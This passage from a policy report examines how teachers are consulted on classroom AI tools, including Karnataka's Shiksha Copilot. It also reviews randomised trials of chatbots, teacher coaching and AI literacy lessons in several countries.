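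The bigger risk is that beginners are easy to impress. Microsoft Research, which developed that tool with a local charity, describes a science teacher, Mahalakshmi A., who doubted that AI had much to offer teachers. She changed her mind during a two-hour workshop where she made several lesson plans. Two hours at a developer's workshop is a poor test of a product, though her enthusiasm may well have lasted. This strengthens the case for the time and support the unions requested. Teachers advising on a purchase need several weeks with the tool in their own classrooms, and preferably a rival product to compare it with.

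### Who speaks for teachers, and for pupils

Ministries can't consult every teacher, so somebody has to choose whom to ask. England's Department for Education has made different choices. Education Business' *Guidance on AI-usage in schools published by DfE* reports that the department worked on its first AI guidance for schools with the Chiltern Learning Trust, which runs a group of schools, and the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body. Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reports that the department then hired a consultancy for £300,000 to work on national standards for how teachers should use AI and technology. The consultancy may talk to many teachers, but it will be accountable to the department because the department is paying it.

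Even people who want to defend teachers can leave them out of the discussion. In July 2026 the National Education Union (NEU) and a think tank held a roundtable on how teachers could use AI without harming their professionalism. The Education Policy Institute's *How can we empower teachers to use AI without undermining their professionalism* lists the attendees as sector experts, leaders of school trusts and academics, but doesn't list classroom teachers as a group. Some attendees may have taught for years, and the union can claim to speak for current teachers.

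The keenest teachers are the most likely to volunteer, so volunteers make poor representatives, just as they make a poor survey sample. Union leaders are elected, but only by members, who may not have had AI in mind when they voted. A ministry could reduce the problem by choosing some of its advisers at random from the payroll, which would bring in teachers who have never used a chatbot and don't want to. It could pay for cover while they attend.

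Teachers who represent their colleagues well may still want things that don't suit pupils. A tool that halves marking time is attractive even if its feedback is slightly worse. Teachers seem aware of this, since The New Indian Express reported that those who said in JanAI's survey that AI made them more effective were especially worried about pupils' dependence on it. The unions want evaluations to cover both workload and pupils' well-being, but they don't say which should count for more when the two conflict.

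Officials can ask pupils as well as teachers. The Department for Education has done research with parents and pupils on AI in education. Tench and colleagues interviewed 31 people aged 15 to 19 and learned things that teachers alone might not have told them. Some students deliberately write worse than they can so that nobody will suspect them of using AI. A teacher who relies on instinct to spot AI-written work has no way of knowing that she caused a student to write a dull essay. In one of the report's classroom exercises, a teacher and her class list possible uses of AI before an assignment and agree which are acceptable. An English teacher could do this in a single lesson, as long as national rules leave some of these decisions to her.

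Consultation can also be a formality. Officials may ask for views after they have made up their minds, or collect so many that they can find support for anything. The department's research with parents and pupils came with a warning that its suggestions would need further research, discussion and consultation before they could become policy. That caution is responsible in a small study, but a government can keep consulting in this way without ever changing anything.

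Teachers can tell whether officials are really consulting them if they see a draft while it can still change, and if officials later publish what they changed and why. India's consultation on its AI curriculum left no public record of this kind. If officials have already decided, it would be better to tell teachers so than to hold a consultation meeting.

### How teachers helped to make Shiksha Copilot

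Teachers in Karnataka, a state in southern India, helped develop an AI tool at several stages, and researchers recorded their involvement in unusual detail. The tool, Shiksha Copilot, writes lesson plans for government schools in English and Kannada, the state's main language. Microsoft Research India developed it with the Sikshana Foundation, a charity that has worked with the state's public schools for more than twenty years. Several of Dennison's co-authors work for Microsoft Research, so this is partly the developers' own account, although they report many unfavourable findings about the tool.

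Microsoft Research began with interviews, workshops, and a pilot in more than ten schools in and around Bengaluru. Microsoft's *India’s schoolteachers are drafting better lesson plans faster, thanks to a copilot* describes a test by 30 teachers in 30 schools. The foundation also held focus groups with 29 teachers, who wanted plans that followed the state syllabus and would work in classrooms with few devices or materials. They also needed plans in the "5E" format that Karnataka's education department requires, which has five phases: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate.

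The developers built the tool around these answers. It draws on the state's textbooks, works on a phone and suggests activities that need no equipment. In one English activity, pupils clap when they hear a consonant and tap their heads when they hear a vowel.

A second group had much more influence over the content. The foundation chose 23 experienced teachers and student teachers as "curators" to correct the plans before anyone used them. The AI drafted the learning objectives for a chapter, and curators revised them. The AI then wrote a full plan from the revised objectives, and the curators checked the plan section by section. A translation model then translated the English plan into Kannada, and other curators checked the translation.

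The objectives needed the most expertise. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the AI gave basic definitions but left out how images form and the types of mirror. Once a curator had corrected the objectives, the English-language plan usually needed little more work. Curators changed 314 of 7,744 sections, or about 4 per cent, and most of the changes were to formatting. English as a subject had the highest rate of changes, about 6 per cent, which the researchers attributed largely to the curators' personal taste.

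Curators edited 94 per cent of the sections in the 26 Kannada plans that the researchers examined. The translations were often too literal, and some used the wrong word, such as the one for glasses where the lesson meant mirrors. This is the study's best evidence for the argument from teachers' knowledge. An English-speaking developer could have found the original plans fine without realising that pupils would get something close to nonsense.

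### What happened when schools used it

Deccan Herald's *AI to train govt school teachers to improve learning outcomes* reports that the state's education department signed an agreement in October 2024 to adopt the tool. The Hindu's *Karnataka launches AI-powered digital assistant for teachers* (2024) puts the first phase at 1,000 teachers. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 1,043 teachers in 757 schools used the tool. Government officials helped choose the teachers, who had three hours of training and could ask mentors for help on WhatsApp.

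Teachers could customise the plans, but on the platform they changed fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 5,500 they made. Interviews showed that experienced teachers also adapted plans in class, using the parts they liked and adding their own ideas without typing them in. Teachers also asked for new features and got at least one, a generator of question papers, in the final month. Their requests for pictures and videos in the plans, and for a way to share their best activities with colleagues, were still open when the study ended.

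Much of the tool's popularity came from the time it saved on paperwork. Teachers have to submit written lesson plans to their superiors. Each plan used to take 45 to 90 minutes, but with Shiksha Copilot most teachers could finish one in under 15. One English teacher with 18 years' experience told the researchers that she and her colleagues submit the same plans every year "just for records", and teach far more than the plans contain. Some authorities insisted on handwritten plans because they believed that writing them out makes teachers think about the content, but teachers in those schools could copy out the AI's version.

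The developers asked teachers how to write the required plans faster, but nobody in the study seems to have asked them whether the department should require the plans. Dropping or shortening the paperwork might have saved the same hours without AI. This is a common limit of consultation on tools, because only the government can change the rule that makes people want the software. The case also modestly supports the argument about compliance, since teachers formally complied with the rule but ignored its purpose. However, the study can't show that they would have taken the rule more seriously if they had helped to write it.

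Among the 406 teachers surveyed both before and after the tool arrived, time spent on lesson planning fell by an average of two hours a week, and stress from teaching demands fell by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale. These changes may not be due to the tool, because there was no comparison group and the second survey came three months after the tool arrived, near the end of the school year, when there are fewer lessons left to plan. The 637 teachers who didn't complete both surveys may also have benefited less from it.

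A rough calculation suggests that the tool can't account for the whole saving, at least on paperwork. About 61 per cent of users opened it on only one day and made an average of 2.6 plans over a ten-week term. Even if each plan saved them the full 90 minutes, they would have saved less than four hours, or about 24 minutes a week. The less active teachers in the survey, who appear to be the same group, reported saving an hour and a half a week. They may also have spent less time looking for activities, or the time of year may explain part of the saving.

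The study didn't measure what pupils learned or show how much teachers' help improved the tool. The foundation could have tested the effect of that help by giving half the teachers plans that no curator had corrected. The uncorrected plans would have been almost identical to the corrected ones in English but probably much worse in Kannada, so a ministry with little money for curators should spend it on the local language first.

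The teachers in this case had very different amounts of power. The 29 in the focus groups were consulted. The curators co-designed the content, though the foundation picked them. The 1,043 users could send feedback or withdraw. The department decided to adopt the tool, and the foundation chose the 146 teachers who got the more expensive features. None of the teachers had a vote on either decision.

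### Shared learning in California

California's school districts set many of their own policies. In September 2026 PACE, a research centre on education policy in the state, published *When AI Use Outpaces District Strategy*, a brief based partly on interviews with districts. It found that individuals' use of GenAI was often ahead of any coordinated policy or support.

PACE recommends ongoing, collaborative professional learning for educators, and gives as an example the work of Lead by Learning, an organisation that supports teachers' learning. Teachers might try a tool with a class, bring what pupils produced to a meeting, and discuss where the tool helped or did harm. The district could then use their conclusions in its guidance. One set of meetings would serve as both training and consultation, which would suit a district with little money. Teachers would also have some experience of AI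 before being consulted, which answers the objection about beginners.

This is still consultation, because the district writes the guidance and can ignore what the teachers found. Interviews are a good way to learn that policies are late or missing. But to show that shared learning leads to better policies, researchers would also need to compare similar districts that hold no such meetings.

India already has places where teachers could meet like this. Dennison and colleagues count nearly 70,000 cluster resource centres, which hold regular meetings for teachers from neighbouring schools, and suggest that staff there could help correct and adapt AI material. They also note that training quality in this system is uneven. CBSE or a state government could ask a few hundred clusters to test a draft rule on homework for a term and report what went wrong. This would cost little, since the meetings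 already take place.

### Bargaining, and projects that leave teachers out

There is the least evidence about the two extremes, where teachers share the decision or have no part in it. The nine British unions call for collective bargaining over AI, but their statement gives no example of a school or college where staff have bargained over a tool or rejected one. The statement therefore isn't evidence that sharing decisions with teachers works better than consulting them.

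By contrast, Dennison and colleagues cite One Laptop per Child, a project to give cheap laptops to children in poorer countries, as an example of how technology can falter when its promoters don't consider teachers' needs and classroom conditions. The example is a useful warning for a ministry about to buy tablets. But laptops also break and need electricity, and teachers' advice could at best have warned the buyers of those problems in time, not solved them.

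A good test of bargaining would compare schools under the same employer, some with a union agreement on AI and some without. Researchers would need to measure how long each school took to adopt a useful tool and to drop a bad one, because a veto can delay both. They would also have to check what pupils gained from the agreement, since pupils don't normally take part in the negotiations.

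## Controlled trials of AI tools, teacher training and AI literacy lessons

The study of Shiksha Copilot in Karnataka had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much of teachers' time savings came from the tool. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets a tool or course and who does not. Both groups go through the same weeks of term and take the same test. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the tool or course is probably the reason.

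Researchers usually report the gap as an effect size, measured in standard deviations, which show how widely scores spread around the average. If pupils average 50 marks on an English test and the standard deviation is 20, an effect size of 0.2 means four extra marks, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of 58 per cent of it. Most things that schools try have a smaller effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education with a median effect of 0.10. A test on exactly what the treated pupils practised will show a larger effect than an ordinary school exam.

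### An ordinary chatbot in Turkish maths lessons

The best-known warning about chatbots is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025). In autumn 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute maths sessions for nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes at a large secondary school in Turkey. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam on very similar problems without help.

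The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some pupils had their textbook and notes, others had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group had a chatbot with extra instructions. Those instructions told the chatbot to give hints instead of answers, and included correct solutions and common mistakes that teachers at the school had supplied. The scores below are from the first version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and are adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

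| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with teachers' notes and hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points (48 per cent) and lowered exam scores by 5.4 points (17 per cent). The standard deviation on the exam was 27.7 points, so the loss was about 0.19 standard deviations. The estimate is rough because it is based on about fifty classes, and the true loss could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points.

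Pupils with the other chatbot more than doubled their practice scores, then did about as well in the exam as pupils who had used only books. The extra instructions prevented most of the harm but produced no measurable gain in learning. A school that looked only at practice scores would have greatly overestimated the chatbot's benefit.

Pupils were no better at judging this. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the version with hints thought it had improved their exam performance.

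The ordinary chatbot might have done harm by giving wrong answers or by giving answers at all. Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51 per cent of the time. They then checked whether pupils lost more marks on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. They estimated that a chatbot that never made a mistake would still have lowered pupils' exam scores by about 3.5 points, nearly two-thirds of the total drop. This fits the researchers' view that pupils relied on the chatbot as a "crutch", although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

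This trial cannot show how much teachers' involvement improved the safer chatbot, because the developers added the teachers' notes and told the chatbot to withhold answers at the same time. Supporters of Cambridge's advice could cite the trial as evidence for involving teachers in design, since the notes contained teachers' knowledge of how their pupils go wrong. But a programmer could have added the rule against answers without asking a teacher. A further group, using a chatbot with the rule but not the notes, would have shown how much the notes contributed.

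### English practice in Nigeria

The World Bank ran the trial closest to the Cambridge report's subject. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school English programme in nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. A teacher gave them an opening prompt on a syllabus topic, then walked round the room to keep them on task. The prompts instructed the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply give answers. Places were allocated by lottery among volunteers, and those who missed out received nothing extra.

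After six weeks, the pupils with places were 0.24 standard deviations ahead in English. They were also 0.21 standard deviations ahead in the schools' own third-term English exam. That exam covered the whole year's work, so the gain wasn't confined to a test that suited the programme.

The cause of the gain is much harder to identify, because pupils with places got a chatbot, up to 18 extra hours of English and a teacher's attention, and the others got none of these. De Simone and colleagues argue that the teacher's time can't explain the gain alone, because human tutoring has little effect in groups this large (30 pupils on average). That is a fair point about the teacher, but 18 hours of English exercises on paper might also have helped. The researchers suggest that a future trial should include a group that teachers tutor without technology.

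Many pupils also missed the final test. Of those with places, 64 per cent took it, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The researchers made cautious assumptions to allow for this and still found a gain. But the result depends heavily on one big school. Without that school, the effect on the whole test, which also covered computers and AI, falls from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.

The paper claims that six weeks of sessions produced as much learning as one and a half to two ordinary school years. The researchers put the normal gain in English for pupils in Nigeria at only about 0.16 standard deviations a year, so a moderate effect converts to a large number of school years. They also project a gain of over two standard deviations from a full year of sessions, but ministries should not plan on this because it assumes that later sessions would help as much as early ones.

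### Chatbots in ordinary lessons

A trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), avoided the problem of extra hours by using a chatbot in pupils' existing lessons. The trial covered 48 maths classrooms with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools. Between October and December 2025, a randomly chosen half of the classrooms used Google's Gemini for about two of their four weekly lessons, in its Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions. Teachers in both groups had the same five to six hours of training.

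The Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Getting answers was the main aim of only 5 per cent of the pupils' conversations with the chatbot. The teachers had also learned a fixed pattern for these lessons, with work in pairs, a class discussion and a summary. Some of the gain may come from that pattern or from the novelty of a tablet.

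Stronger pupils gained more. The researchers estimate that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, while one who started one standard deviation above gained about 0.45. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this and call it a common problem with educational technology. Google has an interest in the main result, but it registered its plan in advance and paid a separate organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests.

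A smaller Google trial in the United Kingdom, run with the maths platform Eedi, made a more demanding comparison, between a supervised AI tutor and human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the results for 165 pupils. Human tutors supervised the AI tutor and could edit its messages before a pupil saw them. Pupils with this tutor solved 66.2 per cent of new problems, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils whose tutors wrote the messages themselves. With so few pupils, the gap might be luck. The researchers also doubt whether the result carries over to other subjects, because maths problems have answers that a tutor can check. Conversations in English mostly have no such answers. In *Launched*, Eedi announces a second trial, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks, which should be large enough to show whether the gap was luck.

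### Explanations and ready-made essays

Ordinary chatbots don't always lower students' scores on tests taken without AI. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All the students could use the internet, and they were randomly assigned to be allowed AI or not. Those allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, when nobody had AI, though the later estimate is borderline statistically significant. The earlier estimate may be somewhat too high, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. It drops to 0.15 when students who admitted breaking the rules are excluded.

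The students' chat logs help explain the difference from Turkey. Most AI users asked for explanations, and they were still ahead a week later. The 9 per cent who only had the chatbot do the work handed in much better essays on the day but had lost the whole advantage a week later. That group was only about seven people, if half of the students were in the AI group, and they chose to use AI that way, so they may have been less interested in gene editing to begin with.

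Contractor and Reyes found six trials that assigned people to use AI in particular ways. In four of them, learners scored higher on later tests when the design steered them towards working with the AI instead of delegating to it. The gain was 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations when pupils had to take notes, and 0.78 with a structured sequence of prompts. Across 14 other studies of AI and learning, the average effect was 0.19.

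The task probably matters as well. Turkish pupils who copied a solution missed the practice they were meant to get, whereas American students who let AI draft a paragraph on gene editing had more time to read about the subject. In an English lesson, pupils usually write a paragraph to practise writing, so the Turkish result may be the better guide to homework essays. A pupil who asks a chatbot why her verb is in the wrong tense is doing something closer to what most of the Americans did.

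### Older models

All of these trials used models that newer ones have overtaken.

| Country | Model | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | GPT-4 | Books and notes | −0.19 (ordinary chatbot), −0.01 (hints) | Bastani and colleagues |
| Nigeria | Copilot, using GPT-4 | No extra sessions | +0.24 in English | De Simone and colleagues |
| United States | Mainly GPT-4o | Internet without AI | +0.21 after a week | Contractor and Reyes |
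| Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 | Google and Fab AI |
| United Kingdom | LearnLM, with human supervision | Human tutors | +5.5 percentage points | *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* |

Today's chatbots would make far fewer mistakes on the Turkish school's problems. That would remove the part of the loss that came from wrong answers, but it would also make copying more rewarding. Pupils who knew that the chatbot was right only half the time had some reason to check its work, and they would have less reason to check a more accurate one.

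Better models have not clearly led to more learning so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical review of university studies, compared ChatGPT-4 with the weaker ChatGPT-3.5 and detected no difference in how much students learned. The tasks may have been easy enough for both models. None of the five trials tested spoken English, where newer models could still help more because older ones were slow and misheard accents.

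### Trials in India

India will soon have much better evidence of its own, from a trial that two researchers at the Indian Institute of Management Calcutta have finished in government schools in Rajasthan. They describe it in *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' trials, but the entry gives no result. Teachers of Classes 7 and 9 used a specially built chatbot on the classroom smartboard to revise maths and science before the annual exams. It offered explanations and questions at three levels of difficulty, and pupils never used it directly. Teachers in the comparison schools revised the same material for the same number of hours without the chatbot.

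Uneven withdrawals weaken the trial, whatever its result. The researchers randomly assigned 43 schools, but seven of the 22 that were to use the chatbot withdrew because their teachers had to help update the electoral roll, while none of the 21 comparison schools withdrew. If election duty had affected seven of the 43 schools at random, the chance that all seven would be chatbot schools was about 1 in 190. The researchers plan to compare the schools that left with those that stayed, and readers need that comparison to judge the result. The researchers registered the trial after collecting the data, and they describe its hypotheses as exploratory for that reason.

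Other Indian trials are testing Gemini. In *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Science*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, classes in grades 6 to 8 used Gemini in a third of science lessons from April to September 2026. Another entry in the registry covers maths lessons in grades 8 and 9 at seven schools in the City Montessori network in Lucknow. These schools are private, so a good result there wouldn't show that the tool works in a village school with unreliable internet.

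Andhra Pradesh has tested an older technology on a much larger scale. EducationWorld reports on a trial from 2023 to 2025, with 14,000 pupils in 120 schools, of software that assessed each child's level and assigned lessons to match. Pupils who used it learned around 2.3 times as much as those who didn't. EducationWorld does not describe the software as a chatbot. A state with money for only one kind of software should probably look at this kind first.

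No comparable trial from Indonesia is known. The most relevant evidence for its ministry comes from the trial in Sierra Leone, where pupils used a tutoring mode under a teacher's direction. This is also the kind of use that Indonesia's decree on AI seems most likely to permit.

### Courses and coaching for teachers

Cambridge wants teachers to keep learning, and the best test of that idea is a South African trial that didn't involve AI. *How to Improve Teaching Practice?* (Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues, 2020) reports on the trial, which compared two ways of training teachers to teach reading to young children in their home language, across 180 state primary schools. Some teachers attended two-day courses at a central venue twice a year. Others had a coach who visited about once a month, watched a lesson, gave feedback and demonstrated techniques. Both groups received the same daily lesson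 plans and reading booklets, and the same people ran the courses and did the coaching. The remaining schools carried on as usual.

After two years, pupils whose teachers had attended courses read 0.12 standard deviations better than pupils in the comparison schools. With coaching, the gain was 0.24. The coached teachers had only slightly more training, about 37 hours a year compared with 34, so the difference came mostly from where and how they spent that time.

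Coaching cost $43 per pupil a year, compared with $31 for the courses, and improved pupils' reading by twice as much.

In the trial by Cilliers and colleagues, classroom observers saw the largest changes in a difficult technique, in which a small group reads aloud while the teacher listens and corrects. Simple whole-class exercises hardly changed. Discussing a chatbot's mistakes with forty pupils seems more like the difficult technique, so coaching may prepare teachers for it better than a lecture would. This is a guess based on reading lessons in South Africa that did not involve AI.

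The trial has other limits. No group received only the lesson plans, which may have produced some of the effect of both programmes. The weakest pupils didn't measurably benefit from either programme. The coaching depended on three experienced people.

Cilliers and colleagues quote a review of teacher training in poorer countries, which found that programmes "vary enormously, both in their form and their effectiveness". Another review of such training was more positive about packages that combine a detailed curriculum, training in how to teach it and extra materials. Many American studies have found that training teachers had no effect on pupils, especially when governments ran it on a large scale. Online coaching is cheaper but seems to work less well, which is a concern for India and Indonesia because both have relied heavily on webinars and apps to train teachers in AI.

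Each South African coach looked after 16 or 17 schools. At that rate, India's 1.5 million schools would need about 90,000 coaches, who would still reach only the teachers of one class in each school. India's cluster resource centres might supply many of these coaches, if their staff were able to coach teachers in AI.

There are far fewer trials of AI training itself, and none are known from India or Indonesia. The World Bank gave all the Nigerian teachers three days of training in a single group, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. In Sierra Leone, Google trained both groups of teachers identically so that training couldn't explain the result. That was right for a trial of Gemini, but it doesn't show whether teachers needed the training. A ministry could find out by giving every school the same chatbot and randomly choosing which schools also get a coach.

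### Time saved on lesson planning

The clearest result on teachers' workload comes from a trial in England. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) followed 259 science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 schools for ten weeks in summer 2024. They randomly chose which schools' teachers would use ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare these lessons and which would avoid all generative AI. In the last five weeks, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group, a saving of about 25 minutes, or 31 per cent.

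This is much less than the two hours a week that Dennison and colleagues recorded in Karnataka. The figure for England covers only part of a teacher's timetable, and teachers in England don't have to write plans in the same official format.

Roy and colleagues also asked a panel of experts to judge samples of both groups' lesson materials without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT. The panel found no evidence of a difference in quality. This is reassuring about AI as an assistant, but most ChatGPT teachers had used it for only one or two tasks, such as writing a quiz, so the result doesn't show how good whole lessons written by AI would be. The trial didn't test what pupils learned. Teachers also used ChatGPT less often over the weeks, so a longer trial might have found a smaller time saving.

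*ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, from the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), the charity that commissioned the trial, gives the result a high security rating. It adds that the consultancy Bain & Company wrote the guide and that the Hg Foundation, which promotes careers in technology, paid for it. All the teachers in the ChatGPT group had access to the guide, so the trial can't show whether the guide made any difference.

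A second English trial was designed to test whether a purpose-built tool saves more time than the chatbots teachers already have. According to EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, primary teachers were randomly assigned in autumn 2025 to plan with or without Aila, Oak's lesson assistant, and both groups could use any other GenAI tool. Results are expected in autumn 2026, according to EEF's *New trial will find out if Oak’s AI-powered lesson planning tool can*. A government considering building its own lesson planner should wait for these results.

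It is easy to read too much into smaller studies of lesson quality. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes a study in which one group of pupils had lessons from ChatGPT's plans and another had lessons from their teachers' plans. Their final scores did not differ significantly, and the paper concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show this. If the researchers used an ordinary t-test, the published statistics imply about 40 pupils in all, and a study of that size would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three.

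Expert ratings of AI lesson plans have been mixed. The same paper mentions 12 teachers who preferred plans from a specialised AI tool. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) cites a study of music lessons in which teachers struggled to tell AI plans from human ones but gave the human ones higher marks, partly because they were more specific and reflected knowledge of a real classroom.

### Lessons in doubting a chatbot

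An AI literacy lesson, as the Cambridge report uses the term, should make pupils better at noticing when a chatbot is wrong or biased. The Nigerian trial comes closest to testing this. In the opening session, teachers warned pupils about invented facts, biased answers and relying on the chatbot too much. At the end, these pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on questions about AI, a bigger gain than they made in English.

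The test was multiple-choice and on paper, so it did not measure how pupils used AI. A pupil can know that chatbots invent things and still copy an invented quotation into an essay. The comparison pupils had no lessons on AI, so they would be expected to score lower. Nobody tested either group again months later.

Contractor and Reyes mention two trials that focused on habits instead of knowledge by giving learners written advice on how to use AI. In one, the advice raised later test scores by 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, it led learners to paste fewer questions straight into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam scores. Written advice is about the cheapest kind of AI literacy lesson, and the mixed results are a reason to test it further. Neither result shows whether learners got better at catching errors.

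A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give each pupil 20 chatbot answers, half of them with a factual mistake, and ask which ones to distrust. They would have to count the right answers pupils flag as well as the wrong ones. Suppose one pupil flags nine of the ten wrong answers but also eight of the ten right ones, while another flags seven wrong answers and two right ones. The second pupil is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the skill a teacher wants, but a test made up only of wrong answers would rank the first pupil higher.

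Bias is harder to score because people disagree about it. In an English class, pupils could say which of a chatbot's corrections to a letter in ordinary Indian English they would accept and why, and teachers from another school could mark their reasons. Both tests would need repeating after a few months with answers from a newer chatbot, which may make different mistakes from the ones pupils learned to spot.

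### Testing rules made with and without teachers

None of these trials compared AI rules that teachers had helped to write with rules that officials wrote alone. The extra instructions in the Turkish chatbot come closest, but they are part of a tool rather than a school policy. Researchers can assign rules to schools at random as easily as they assign software, and the South African trial shows that a government can run this kind of comparison across 180 schools.

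An Indian state that wanted rules on pupils' data and on AI in homework could randomly assign 180 clusters of neighbouring schools to three groups of 60. Schools in the first group would receive rules from the education department. In each cluster in the second group, teachers would meet for a term and write their own rules, within the law. Each cluster in the third group would receive, word for word, the rules that teachers in a cluster in the second group had written.

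The last group would make it possible to test two of the arguments for involving teachers separately: that they know what works in classrooms, and that they follow their own rules more willingly. If borrowed rules work better than the department's, teachers' knowledge has improved the content. If teachers follow their own rules more closely than other teachers follow the same rules when borrowed, the effect comes from taking part. The difference would matter to a ministry because it could copy good rules to every school for almost nothing, while involving teachers would take a term of meetings at each school.

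The main outcome could be the share of teachers who still type pupils' names or marks into public chatbots. In JanAI's survey, more than half of the teachers who used AI had done something like this. With ten AI-using teachers from each cluster, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference between 50 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in another, provided that teachers in the same cluster don't behave too much alike. Detecting smaller differences would need more clusters. Teachers may not admit to breaking a rule, particularly one they wrote, so the survey should be anonymous. Pupils should also write a short piece of English without AI at the start and end of the year, because they could learn less even under rules that teachers like and follow.

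The state would also have to learn from Rajasthan. Clusters that must hold meetings will drop out more often than those that only receive a circular, so the researchers should keep surveying the clusters that drop out and count them in their original group. Someone should also check the election calendar before the trial starts.
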